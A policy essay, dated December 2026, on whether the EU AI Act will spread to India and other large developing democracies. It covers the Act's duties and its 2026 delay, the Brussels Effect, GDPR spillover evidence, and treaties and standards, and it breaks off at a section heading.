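# Will European AI regulation spread to India and other large developing democracies?

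## The question and the European AI rules at issue

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence in any large market. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

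India now has to decide how to respond to the European rules. Its government has so far handled AI through ministry notices, voluntary guidelines and changes to its internet rules, and it plans an AI law. It could copy the European law, write a different one, or legislate lightly and rely on the rules companies already follow because of Europe, hoping that Indian users get much the same protection without an Indian law requiring it.

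### What counts as spread

That last option rests on what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because of the size of the EU's market, without treaties or force. This can happen in two ways. In de facto diffusion, companies follow EU rules in countries whose law does not require it, typically because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two. In de jure diffusion, another country writes similar rules into its own law. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a parliament can pass an EU-like statute that nobody enforces, and a company can run one compliance programme worldwide even where the local parliament has not acted.

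Extraterritorial scope, which is easy to mistake for diffusion, means that EU law binds a foreign company directly because someone in the EU uses its product or output.

Take a firm in Bengaluru that has built software for screening CVs. A manufacturer in Stuttgart sends it several thousand job applications, the software ranks them on a server in Bengaluru, and a shortlist goes back to Germany. Nobody has sold or installed the software in Europe. The AI Act covers the firm all the same. Its Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends to companies in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act's preamble explains why. Without such a clause, according to *Recital 22* in the European Commission's edition, a European company could get around the law by contracting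 the work out, and the recital's own example is very close to the Stuttgart one. (The recital speaks of output "intended" for use in the Union, which is narrower than the article. How much a foreign firm has to foresee is therefore somewhat open, but a firm with a German client can hardly plead ignorance.)

If the same firm runs the same software for an employer in Pune, no output reaches the EU and the AI Act does not apply. If the firm still tests for bias and writes European-style documentation for this client, that is de facto diffusion; if the Indian Parliament passes a law requiring it to do so, that is de jure diffusion. The Stuttgart contract is neither, because it shows how far EU law reaches, not whether anyone outside Europe has adopted the rules. Indian technology firms do a great deal of work for European clients, so counting such contracts as diffusion would make the Brussels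 Effect appear nearly everywhere.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A company that changes someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. This matters to the many firms, in India and elsewhere, whose business is adapting other people's software. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and most systems under free and open-source licences. An open-source system is still covered if its use is high-risk or falls under the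 bans or the transparency rules.

The duties grow with the risk of the use. Most AI systems pose little or no risk and carry no specific obligations. At the other end are the prohibited practices, of which the European Commission's *AI Act* page now counts nine. Eight bans have applied since February 2025:

- manipulation or deception that causes significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation to the same effect
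- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these have exceptions, and the one for policing is wide. Police may use live identification to search for victims of abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours. A country that copied the ban without its conditions, or the exceptions without the approval requirement, would have quite a different rule.

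The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to providers who intend that use and to those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly allow it because they lack reasonable safeguards.

The Act's heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. A provider can argue that a system with an Annex III use poses no significant risk, but it must document that judgement and register the system.

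CV screening is on the list, so the Bengaluru firm must manage risks throughout its system's life. Its training and test data must meet quality criteria, including checks for bias. It must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance, keep logs, design the system so that a human can oversee and override the ranking, and reach adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system. Before release, the software must pass a conformity assessment, which the firm carries out itself; among the listed uses, only biometric systems involve outside assessors. The firm must also register the software in an EU database, monitor it after release and report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people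 to oversee the system and, if they are public bodies or certain private ones such as lenders, assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it.

The Act's duties depend heavily on words like "adequate", which technical standards are supposed to define. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with the corresponding duty. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. The lack of these standards turned out to be the Act's weak point.

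The transparency duties are lighter and apply to many more products. Under *Article 50* in the European Commission's edition, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission's guidance, summarised on its page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, excludes source code and purely machine-to-machine output from the marking duty.

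General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT, have their own chapter of rules, separate from those on how AI is used. The most capable models must meet additional safety requirements.

Fines for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the compliance vendor Legiscope's *EU AI Act Effective Dates*. Fines for breaching the transparency rules and most high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3%. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. National authorities handle most enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI inside the largest online platforms.

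These powers are weaker against a foreign firm than one would expect from the scope clause. For example, the AI Office can enter business premises only in the Union. Against a Bengaluru company with no European office, the authorities would probably have to rely on the German client and the threat of lost European business. That is fairly close to the market pressure on which the Brussels Effect depends, even though the law binds the company directly.

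### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

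The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the grace periods from the amended text, and the date for older general-purpose models from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* by the law firm Kennedys.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; duty to promote staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name authorities and set penalties |
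| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; machine-readable marking for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses (hiring, credit and so on) |
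| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The AI Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for new general-purpose models apply today, but its rules for high-risk systems do not. Those rules are most of what people have in mind when they talk about copying the Act.

The European Parliament and the Council said the delay was needed because standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were not ready on time. In their account, this made compliance a heavier burden than expected, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. They also maintained that the amendment would not lower the level of protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the high-risk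 standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed both the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the delay only gives Brussels more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that starting them later does not solve this problem.

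The disagreement is about why compliance looked so costly. If the problem was that nobody could tell companies what "adequate" accuracy or oversight meant, standards will mostly fix it, and allowing sixteen more months for the listed uses was sensible. If the duties themselves are too heavy, companies will face the same problem in late 2027, even with standards in place. One published standard is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Raposo's description fits the part of the Act that another country would be most likely to borrow, because the main duties on a hiring or credit system are the same as in 2024 except for the date they apply. It fits the rest less well, because the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into its own sectoral law, softened the duty to train staff, gave medium-sized companies some of the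 relief that small ones already had, and added a ban.

Because of the delay, the high-risk rules have no enforcement record for other countries to learn from. No authority has fined anyone under them, no court has interpreted them, and nobody knows what they cost or how much discrimination they prevent. A drafter who copies the AI Act's high-risk chapter in 2026 has only the text to go on. India had much more evidence about data protection when its Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. European regulators had been enforcing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for five years, and an Indian drafter could see which provisions worked and which mainly produced forms to fill in.

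Evidence on the listed uses will also build up slowly after December 2027, and useful evidence seems unlikely before 2029 or so. A high-risk system already on the European market by the December 2027 deadline is exempt from the duties as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same system afterwards. Vendors therefore have a reason to release early and avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030.

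A country that copied the European rules would also face the problem that delayed them. Its parliament could quickly adopt a duty to make AI systems accurate and robust, but it would then need standards, assessors and an authority with technical staff, which the EU did not have ready for its own deadline. Officials in New Delhi who doubt the European model can now point out that Europe itself postponed it, while those who favour it can answer that the extra time lets India watch before it commits.

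Because of the delay, a firm that sells hiring software in Germany and India has no high-risk duties in force in either country today. If it has not rebuilt its Indian product to European specifications, that is weak evidence about whether it will do so in 2028. The bans, the transparency duties and the rules on general-purpose models are a fairer test of de facto diffusion for now, though enforcement by the AI Office and the national authorities began only four months ago.

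### Why these four countries

India is the largest case, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are the natural comparisons. All four are middle-income democracies and G20 members. None is a candidate for EU membership, so none has to align its law with Europe's to join. They all use a great deal of AI from American and Chinese companies, and those companies have an interest in which rules prevail. Each country has also passed a general data protection law, which shows how it responded to an earlier European model. Unlike the others, South Africa's law dates from 2013 and drew on the EU directive that preceded the GDPR.

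China has its own body of AI rules and no competitive elections, so studying it would answer a different question. Rich democracies such as Japan and South Korea have regulators with far more money and staff. Choosing four big countries biases the answer somewhat, because a government with a large home market can refuse the EU, or bargain with it, when a small one often cannot. A European-style law that fails to take hold in India might still do well in countries a fiftieth of its size.

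## When companies apply European rules outside Europe

A company that sells an AI product in both Germany and India must make the German version comply with the AI Act. It can then sell that version in India too, or keep a separate Indian one. Bradford's theory of de facto diffusion is largely about when selling a single version is more profitable than maintaining two.

### Bradford's five conditions

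Bradford argues that companies apply a jurisdiction's rules abroad when five conditions hold. The jurisdiction's market must be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. Its regulators must be able to write workable rules and punish companies that break them. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have nothing to change abroad. They must apply to buyers who cannot easily move away. People in Munich will not emigrate to avoid a higher price, for example, but a hedge fund can take its assets out of Europe. Finally, it must be costly to make different versions of the product for different regions.

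Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted these conditions to AI, using the European Commission's draft of April 2021. They estimated that the EU has at least 15% of the world AI market, but added that market size is not enough, because the rules spread only if companies apply them abroad. EU chemicals regulation spread widely because large multinationals dominate that industry, while EU rules on metals did not, because most metal firms sell close to home. They also argued that a large European market keeps companies in Europe, but that whether those companies apply European rules elsewhere depends on how large Europe is compared with their other markets.

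They rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high in general but were less sure about AI. The Commission expected the Act to require between one and 25 extra staff in each member state. The EU's record on data protection was mixed. European regulators had issued some large fines, but many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred there remained unresolved. The missing technical standards that forced the 2026 delay are further evidence against the EU's capacity to regulate AI.

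How buyers respond to compliance matters most for India. The AI Act covers imports, so European customers cannot avoid it by switching suppliers, but Indian customers can buy from a competitor that ignores it. A company that complies in India may lose sales there if compliance makes its product slower or more expensive. It may also gain sales if Indian buyers take European compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's CE mark on physical goods.

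Siegmann and Anderljung asked how early in development a company has to split, or "fork", a product into European and non-European versions. A duty to use more representative training data may force the company to collect new data and train again, so the two versions would need separate models. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot requires just a line of text, which the company can show only to European visitors.

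### What they forecast, and what has happened since

Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply parts of the Act outside Europe, but less of it than the general features of the AI industry would suggest. The Commission had estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk. Many of the uses listed as high-risk are by governments, which often prefer domestic suppliers, or in industries such as consumer credit, where national rules already divide the market.

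| Type of system | Forecast in 2022 of de facto diffusion | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys and other regulated products | Likely, where the Act adds new requirements | High-risk duties start in August 2028 |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible, if buyers see compliance as quality | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification | Possible | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
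| Credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, policing | Unlikely | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Duties for new models since August 2025 |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, but weak | Transparency duties since August 2026 |
| Prohibited practices | Mostly unlikely | Eight bans since February 2025, a ninth since this month |

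They were most confident about medical devices. Manufacturers spend heavily on studies that show a device is safe and effective. A second version could mean repeating the studies, so manufacturers tend to build one device that satisfies both European and American regulators. The argument is convincing, but nobody can check it, or the forecasts for hiring and credit, until the high-risk duties start.

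The forecast for general-purpose models has aged best. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for them at all, and Siegmann and Anderljung thought diffusion plausible if the final law added some, which it did. These are also the models that are most expensive to build twice. (Several leading developers have since signed an EU code that covers safety testing, though they might have tested their models anyway.)

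### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote the company's decision as a comparison of profits outside Europe, which a simple rule can capture. Let R be the company's yearly revenue in India, F the yearly cost of keeping a separate Indian version, and c the share of R that it would lose by selling the European version there. If it sells the European version, it keeps (1 − c)R. If it builds a separate one, it keeps R − F. The European version is the better choice when (1 − c)R is greater than R − F, which simplifies to

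F > cR.

The loss c includes customers who leave because the compliant product is worse or more expensive, and any compliance work the company has to repeat for its Indian users. F includes a second round of development and testing, a second set of documents, and the work of distinguishing Indian customers from European ones. Neither c nor F includes the cost of designing the European version, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

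Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $300 million a year in India and would lose 2% of that, or $6 million, by selling its European version there. If the European rules required a differently trained model, and a separate Indian model cost $20 million a year, Indian users would get the European model because a separate one would cost more than it saved. If the $6 million loss came from notices that put users off, a second interface without them might cost only $0.5 million, and Indian users would get that interface. The separate model would be worth having only if the European one lost the company more than 6.7% of its Indian revenue, compared with 0.17% for the separate interface.

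The company can make this calculation separately for each requirement, so it may well sell the European model in India with an Indian interface. It tends to keep changes deep in the product, such as different training data or a more robust model, when it sells outside Europe. It tends to drop notices, complaint routes and legal rights, because they are at the edge of the product or outside it and are cheap to remove.

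Company procedures fall somewhere in between. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the Commission which estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that has one for Europe would probably use it for its Indian products too. Human oversight is different because the company has to pay more people as the number of decisions grows.

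The rule also explains why companies keep some cheap changes outside Europe. If Indian customers do not mind a notice, c is close to zero, and even a trivial F is a reason to leave the notice in place. If they like it, c is negative and the company has no reason to remove it. Concern for reputation can also lead companies to keep a change. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism Nestlé received for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and they expected journalists and AI companies' own staff to be similarly unforgiving of double standards. That seems right for a scandal over a biased hiring tool, but a missing chatbot label in India seems unlikely to cause much outrage.

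### How companies behaved under the GDPR

The GDPR is the best available test, because it has applied to companies since May 2018. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. For each site, they counted the domains of outside companies that supplied material such as advertisements, analytics and videos. Loading this material can pass data about the visitor to the outside company, and if that company sends back a cookie, it can recognise the visitor's device later. They grouped the sites by the location of the owner and the audience and estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect.

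| Owner | Audience | Did the GDPR apply? | Change in third-party domains | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Peukert and colleagues read the last row as a sign of a Brussels Effect, because these sites cut back even though the law did not cover them. The effect was small, and much of it was brief. By November 2018 these sites were loading material from far more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of third-party cookies had returned to its old level by the autumn. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, around when new versions of Safari and Firefox began to block tracking cookies.

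It is also doubtful that the one-version rule explains the dip, because a website with no European audience has no European version to extend to everyone else. Fear of the law seems a better explanation. Peukert and colleagues note that the GDPR left firms outside Europe very unsure whether it covered them, and they found that the cuts came mostly from sites outside the thousand most popular. Bradford's theory predicts that large multinationals would lead instead. A small site that removes a few trackers because it fears a European fine is responding to the GDPR's extraterritorial scope, or to a mistaken idea of it. Peukert and colleagues also acknowledge that their study has no comparison group unaffected by the GDPR, so other events in the spring of 2018 may account for part of the change.

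Later work is more discouraging for the theory. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) checked archived copies of 85 websites outside the EU with no observed European traffic. About 94% had not changed their privacy interfaces, and the rest had made slight changes that fell short of compliance. These sites had little reason to change, so the result mainly shows that the GDPR did not become a worldwide norm that people followed for its own sake.

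A second check in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* comes closer to testing whether companies run one version of a site for everyone. It looks at non-European sites that had European visitors. If the sites with the most Europeans had applied GDPR-style changes to all users, and those changes put people off, their traffic from outside Europe should have fallen relative to other sites, but it grew. This is evidence against a spillover that drove users away, though the check would miss changes that users did not mind or notice.

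Facebook's response to the GDPR is the clearest case of a company removing legal rights while promising to keep the product the same. Until 2018, its users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with Facebook Ireland. Because the GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever their users live, it would have applied to nearly 1.9 billion of these users. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, a Reuters report, says that Facebook changed its terms just before the law took effect so that only Europeans would keep the Irish contract. Facebook moved the other 1.5 billion, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to contracts with its American company. They included its users in India. LinkedIn made a similar change in the same month.

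Facebook said, "We apply the same privacy protections everywhere", and promised to offer the European privacy controls to the rest of the world. Even if it kept that promise, the 1.5 billion users could no longer complain to the Irish data protection authority or sue in Irish courts. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, told Reuters that Facebook would also have more freedom with data such as browsing histories, which American law protects less. Rewriting the contract cost Facebook very little, while keeping it would have exposed the company to fines of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue over the data of another 1.5 billion people.

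Some evidence suggests that companies do extend European rights to users elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, two rights that the GDPR grants. But a site has to build tools to delete or export Europeans' data, and it can then easily offer those tools to everyone. An Indian user may therefore have the tools but no one to turn to if they don't work or the company withdraws them.

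### AI products that reach Europe late

Companies can also hold a product back from Europe while releasing it elsewhere. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would delay Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on iPhones in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features arrived there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Neither company redesigned the product it offered elsewhere to suit Europe.

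Both disputes weaken one step in Bradford's argument, although they concerned laws other than the AI Act and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for delays. The size of the European market may eventually bring companies back, as it did Apple, but by then users elsewhere have a version designed without regard to European rules. If the company can satisfy Europe by adjusting the product there later, those users will keep the original version. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, Tesla met revised European rules on driver assistance with a software update that cut back Autopilot functions on cars already on the road in Europe, and it left cars elsewhere unchanged.

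*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more optimistic. It draws on a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country. Foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but most of them presumably sell in Europe and have to comply there. A mention in an annual report does not show whether a company treats its Indian customers any differently. The article concedes that mentions are not the real test and says that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by making versions for Europe alone.

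### Engler's case for a limited effect

Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) that the Act's influence abroad would be limited. He accepted that manufacturers of regulated products would often follow the Act worldwide, since a second production line is expensive. But he doubted that the EU would set those rules alone. European standards bodies work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments can influence the standards before anyone has to follow them.

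For services such as hiring, Engler distinguished between platforms and local software. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending candidates learn from one worldwide network of users. The European part is hard to separate, so changes made for Europe would reach everyone. A developer that builds CV-screening tools for multinational clients, by contrast, already makes separate models for different jobs, languages and regions. It has therefore already paid most of F, and can apply the Act only to the models used in Europe. Engler thought that such a developer might keep performance logs everywhere, because the software is easy to reuse, but outside Europe would skip the more laborious work of cleaning data, testing models and paying people to oversee them.

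Siegmann and Anderljung, who had read Engler, offered a partial reply a few months later. A regional product can depend on a global supplier. If hiring tools in Germany and India both run on the same general-purpose model, and its developer has to change that model so that the German tool can comply, the Indian tool changes too. Even if the law doesn't require the developer to make the change, European clients may demand it in their contracts. This argument has become stronger since 2022, as more software companies build on a few large models instead of training their own.

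The strength of this reply depends on how much compliance changes the shared model. If the vendor of the German tool can fix its problems by training the model a little more on its own data, or by filtering the output, the shared model stays the same and nothing changes in India. Siegmann and Anderljung treated this as an open empirical question. They also used the point against Engler's LinkedIn example, since even a worldwide platform can meet some requirements with shallow changes for Europeans only. Their reply therefore suggests that diffusion is more likely for local software, and less likely for platforms, than Engler argued, but it leaves Engler's general conclusion mostly intact.

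They also disagreed with Engler about chatbots, arguing that a website can tell only its European visitors that they are talking to a machine. Engler expected most websites to tell everyone, because nobody would build a second chatbot to avoid one sentence. He was less sure about phone apps, which companies often already make country by country. For this disclosure, F and cR are both close to zero, so the theory gives no firm prediction and companies may simply follow habit. Now that the transparency duties apply, researchers could settle the disagreement fairly soon by opening the same chatbots from Berlin and Delhi.

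### Many users and little revenue

India has a very large number of users who each bring in little money. This makes a company less likely to build a separate model for India and more likely to offer the European one there, unless it makes a cheaper model for other reasons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's $300 million comes from 500 million Indian users who bring in 60 cents each, while 50 million users in a richer country bring in $60 each, or $3 billion. If the European version loses 2% of revenue in either place, the loss is $6 million in India and $60 million in the richer country. A separate model that costs $20 million a year would be worth building for the richer country but not for India.

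The result reverses when each additional user adds to the cost of compliance. Suppose human reviewers and complaint handling cost five cents per user per year. The company would spend $2.5 million in the richer country, less than 0.1% of its revenue there, and $25 million in India, more than 8% of its revenue there. Lower Indian wages would reduce the second figure, but the company would still have a strong reason not to offer these services in India, and it could leave them out without building a separate model. Content moderation gives an idea of how many workers such services can require. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators, and they expected such numbers to rise almost in proportion to users as long as machines could not do the work.

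Indian users are least likely to get the European protections that depend on people. Those protections also matter most to someone an automated system has wrongly rejected for a job.

Companies may also have separated their Indian products already. Different languages push them that way, and Siegmann and Anderljung list India and Indonesia among the countries with laws that require companies to keep certain data at home. Once a company runs separate systems for such reasons, a further difference costs little. Where the Indian government buys from domestic suppliers with no European business, for policing or welfare, there is no European version to inherit in the first place. (Indian firms that earn most of their money in Europe are in the opposite position, since India is then the market that may not justify its own version.)

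The requirements on training data may work poorly outside Europe, even though they shape the model itself. The 2021 draft asked providers of high-risk systems to take account of the geographical setting where the systems would be used, and Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a strict reading could push companies to build separate models for separate regions. A vendor that tests a hiring system for Germany tests it on the kind of people who apply for jobs there. It would have no reason to check whether the system marks down applicants by caste, which Indian surnames often reveal. If the vendor sells the German model in India unchanged, the bias test will not have been designed for Indian applicants. If it retrains the model on Indian data, it has already paid for a separate version, and no European rule obliges it to test that version.

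## How European rules enter other countries' laws

The AI Act cannot make a vendor test its hiring software for caste bias in India, but an Indian drafter could take the Act's duty to check data for bias and rewrite it with caste in mind. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes by which EU rules get into another country's law:

- a government adopts the EU text as a blueprint
- the EU's approach enters treaties and technical standards, which other countries then adopt
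- companies that already follow EU rules ask for matching law at home
- the EU attaches conditions to trade or data flows

They expected blueprints, treaties and standards to matter most for AI.

### Copying the text

Ministries and parliaments copy a foreign law when it addresses a problem they also face. Siegmann and Anderljung think copying is more likely when the issue is on a country's own political agenda and when the EU has legislated first and promotes its law abroad. The EU promoted its approach to data protection, for example, by supporting Kenya's bill and later presenting it as a model for other countries.

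The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden call it learning when a government copies a law after seeing it work, and imitation when it copies a law before anyone knows whether it works. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so a country that copies them now is imitating.

Governments that copy EU rules also choose what to leave out. China has borrowed from EU rules on chemicals, toy safety, mergers and the labelling of genetically modified food, often soon after the EU adopted them. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 protects citizens against companies much as the GDPR does, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that it does not restrict the state's use of data. A government could just as easily drop the AI Act's limits on live face recognition by police. Siegmann and Anderljung are more hopeful about liberal democracies, where many voters worry about how the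 state uses AI.

Other countries can borrow the Act's duties more easily than its structure. Many would rather leave AI in banking to the banking regulator and AI in medicine to the health regulator than pass one law for everything. A banking regulator could still apply the Act's requirements on documentation, data quality and human oversight to lenders. Exporters would have little reason to object, because they care much more about whether requirements are compatible than about which office enforces them.

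Enforcing a law costs more than copying one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gives examples from African data protection laws in its January 2026 paper *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. Egypt passed its law in 2020 and two years later had still not set up the agency to enforce it. Kenya's regulator reported that it lacked 76% of the resources its plan required. Cape Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and fined nobody.

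### Treaties and technical standards

EU negotiators and European technical experts can also try to get their ideas into international texts, which other governments then adopt without consulting EU law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, calls this a Brussels effect "at one remove" from EU legislation.

Siegmann and Anderljung cite a report by the campaign group Access Now, which found that many ideas from the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared in the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Forty-two countries signed those principles, which heavily influenced a later G20 declaration. European ideas may have reached India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa this way, since all four belong to the G20, but the declaration is not binding. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, only a month after the EU published its final guidelines, so the two groups must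 have been drafting at the same time and may have influenced each other.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a more ambitious attempt because it is a binding treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It says the convention requires governments to make sure that people affected by an AI system get enough information to challenge its decisions and have somewhere to complain. Governments must also assess the risks AI poses to human rights and democracy, and allow for bans on some uses. EUbusiness lists several concepts that the convention shares with the AI Act, including the risk-based approach and detailed documentation for high-risk systems. When the EU signed the convention in September 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported.

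The Council of Europe's AI convention has not spread very far yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, and India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were not among them. None of these four countries helped write the text, though Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay did. Any country may apply to join. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and only the EU had ratified it by that date.

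Joining the convention would not commit India to anything like the AI Act. Governments must either apply its provisions to private companies directly or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. The EU has declared that it will meet this obligation through the AI Act, but India could rely on much lighter rules.

Technical standards spread more easily, because a national standards body can adopt one without a vote in parliament. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers the procedures an organisation should set up, maintain and keep improving to manage AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2023. India adopted it unchanged in July 2024, according to the foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

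India adopted the ISO standard about two years before Europe did, which suggests that its adoption was not a case of European rules spreading. ISO published the standard before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and Europe adopted the ISO text only in 2026, as the designation of the Slovenian edition in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* shows. European experts may have influenced the text while ISO was drafting it, but showing this would require evidence from the drafting itself.

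The EU has often been successful at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Siegmann and Anderljung attribute this partly to Europe's hierarchical system for product standards, which makes it easier to present a common position than the decentralised American system does. The EU may have less success with AI standards, because the United States and China now treat them as a matter of national security and put more effort into them. The EU also tends to want stricter rules than most other ISO members, which puts it at a disadvantage if a majority decides.

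### Companies that want their competitors to comply

If a multinational already follows EU rules in India, an Indian law with the same requirements would cost it little, but would cost an Indian competitor with no European business a good deal. The multinational therefore has a reason to lobby for such a law. The government also has less reason to fear the cost to business, since some of the largest companies already comply.

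Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of an EU rule spreading because companies subject to it promoted similar rules elsewhere. European companies under an EU scheme for auditing and disclosing their environmental performance joined with the green movement to do this, which led to the environmental management standard ISO 14001 in 1996. ISO 14001 is an international standard, however, not a national law. After the GDPR took effect, the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for similar privacy law in the United States, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell how much lobbying followed. They found the pattern more common inside the United States, where companies that must meet a strict Californian rule often want the same rule nationwide.

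Companies will lobby in this way only where de facto diffusion has already happened. A company that sells a separate, cheaper version in India would be worse off under a law that required the European one. Companies that sell the European version in India would probably ask for rules they already follow there, such as those on testing or documentation. They would have little reason to ask for the human review and complaint handling that they leave out, so their lobbying is unlikely to bring India those protections.

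### Conditions on trade and data

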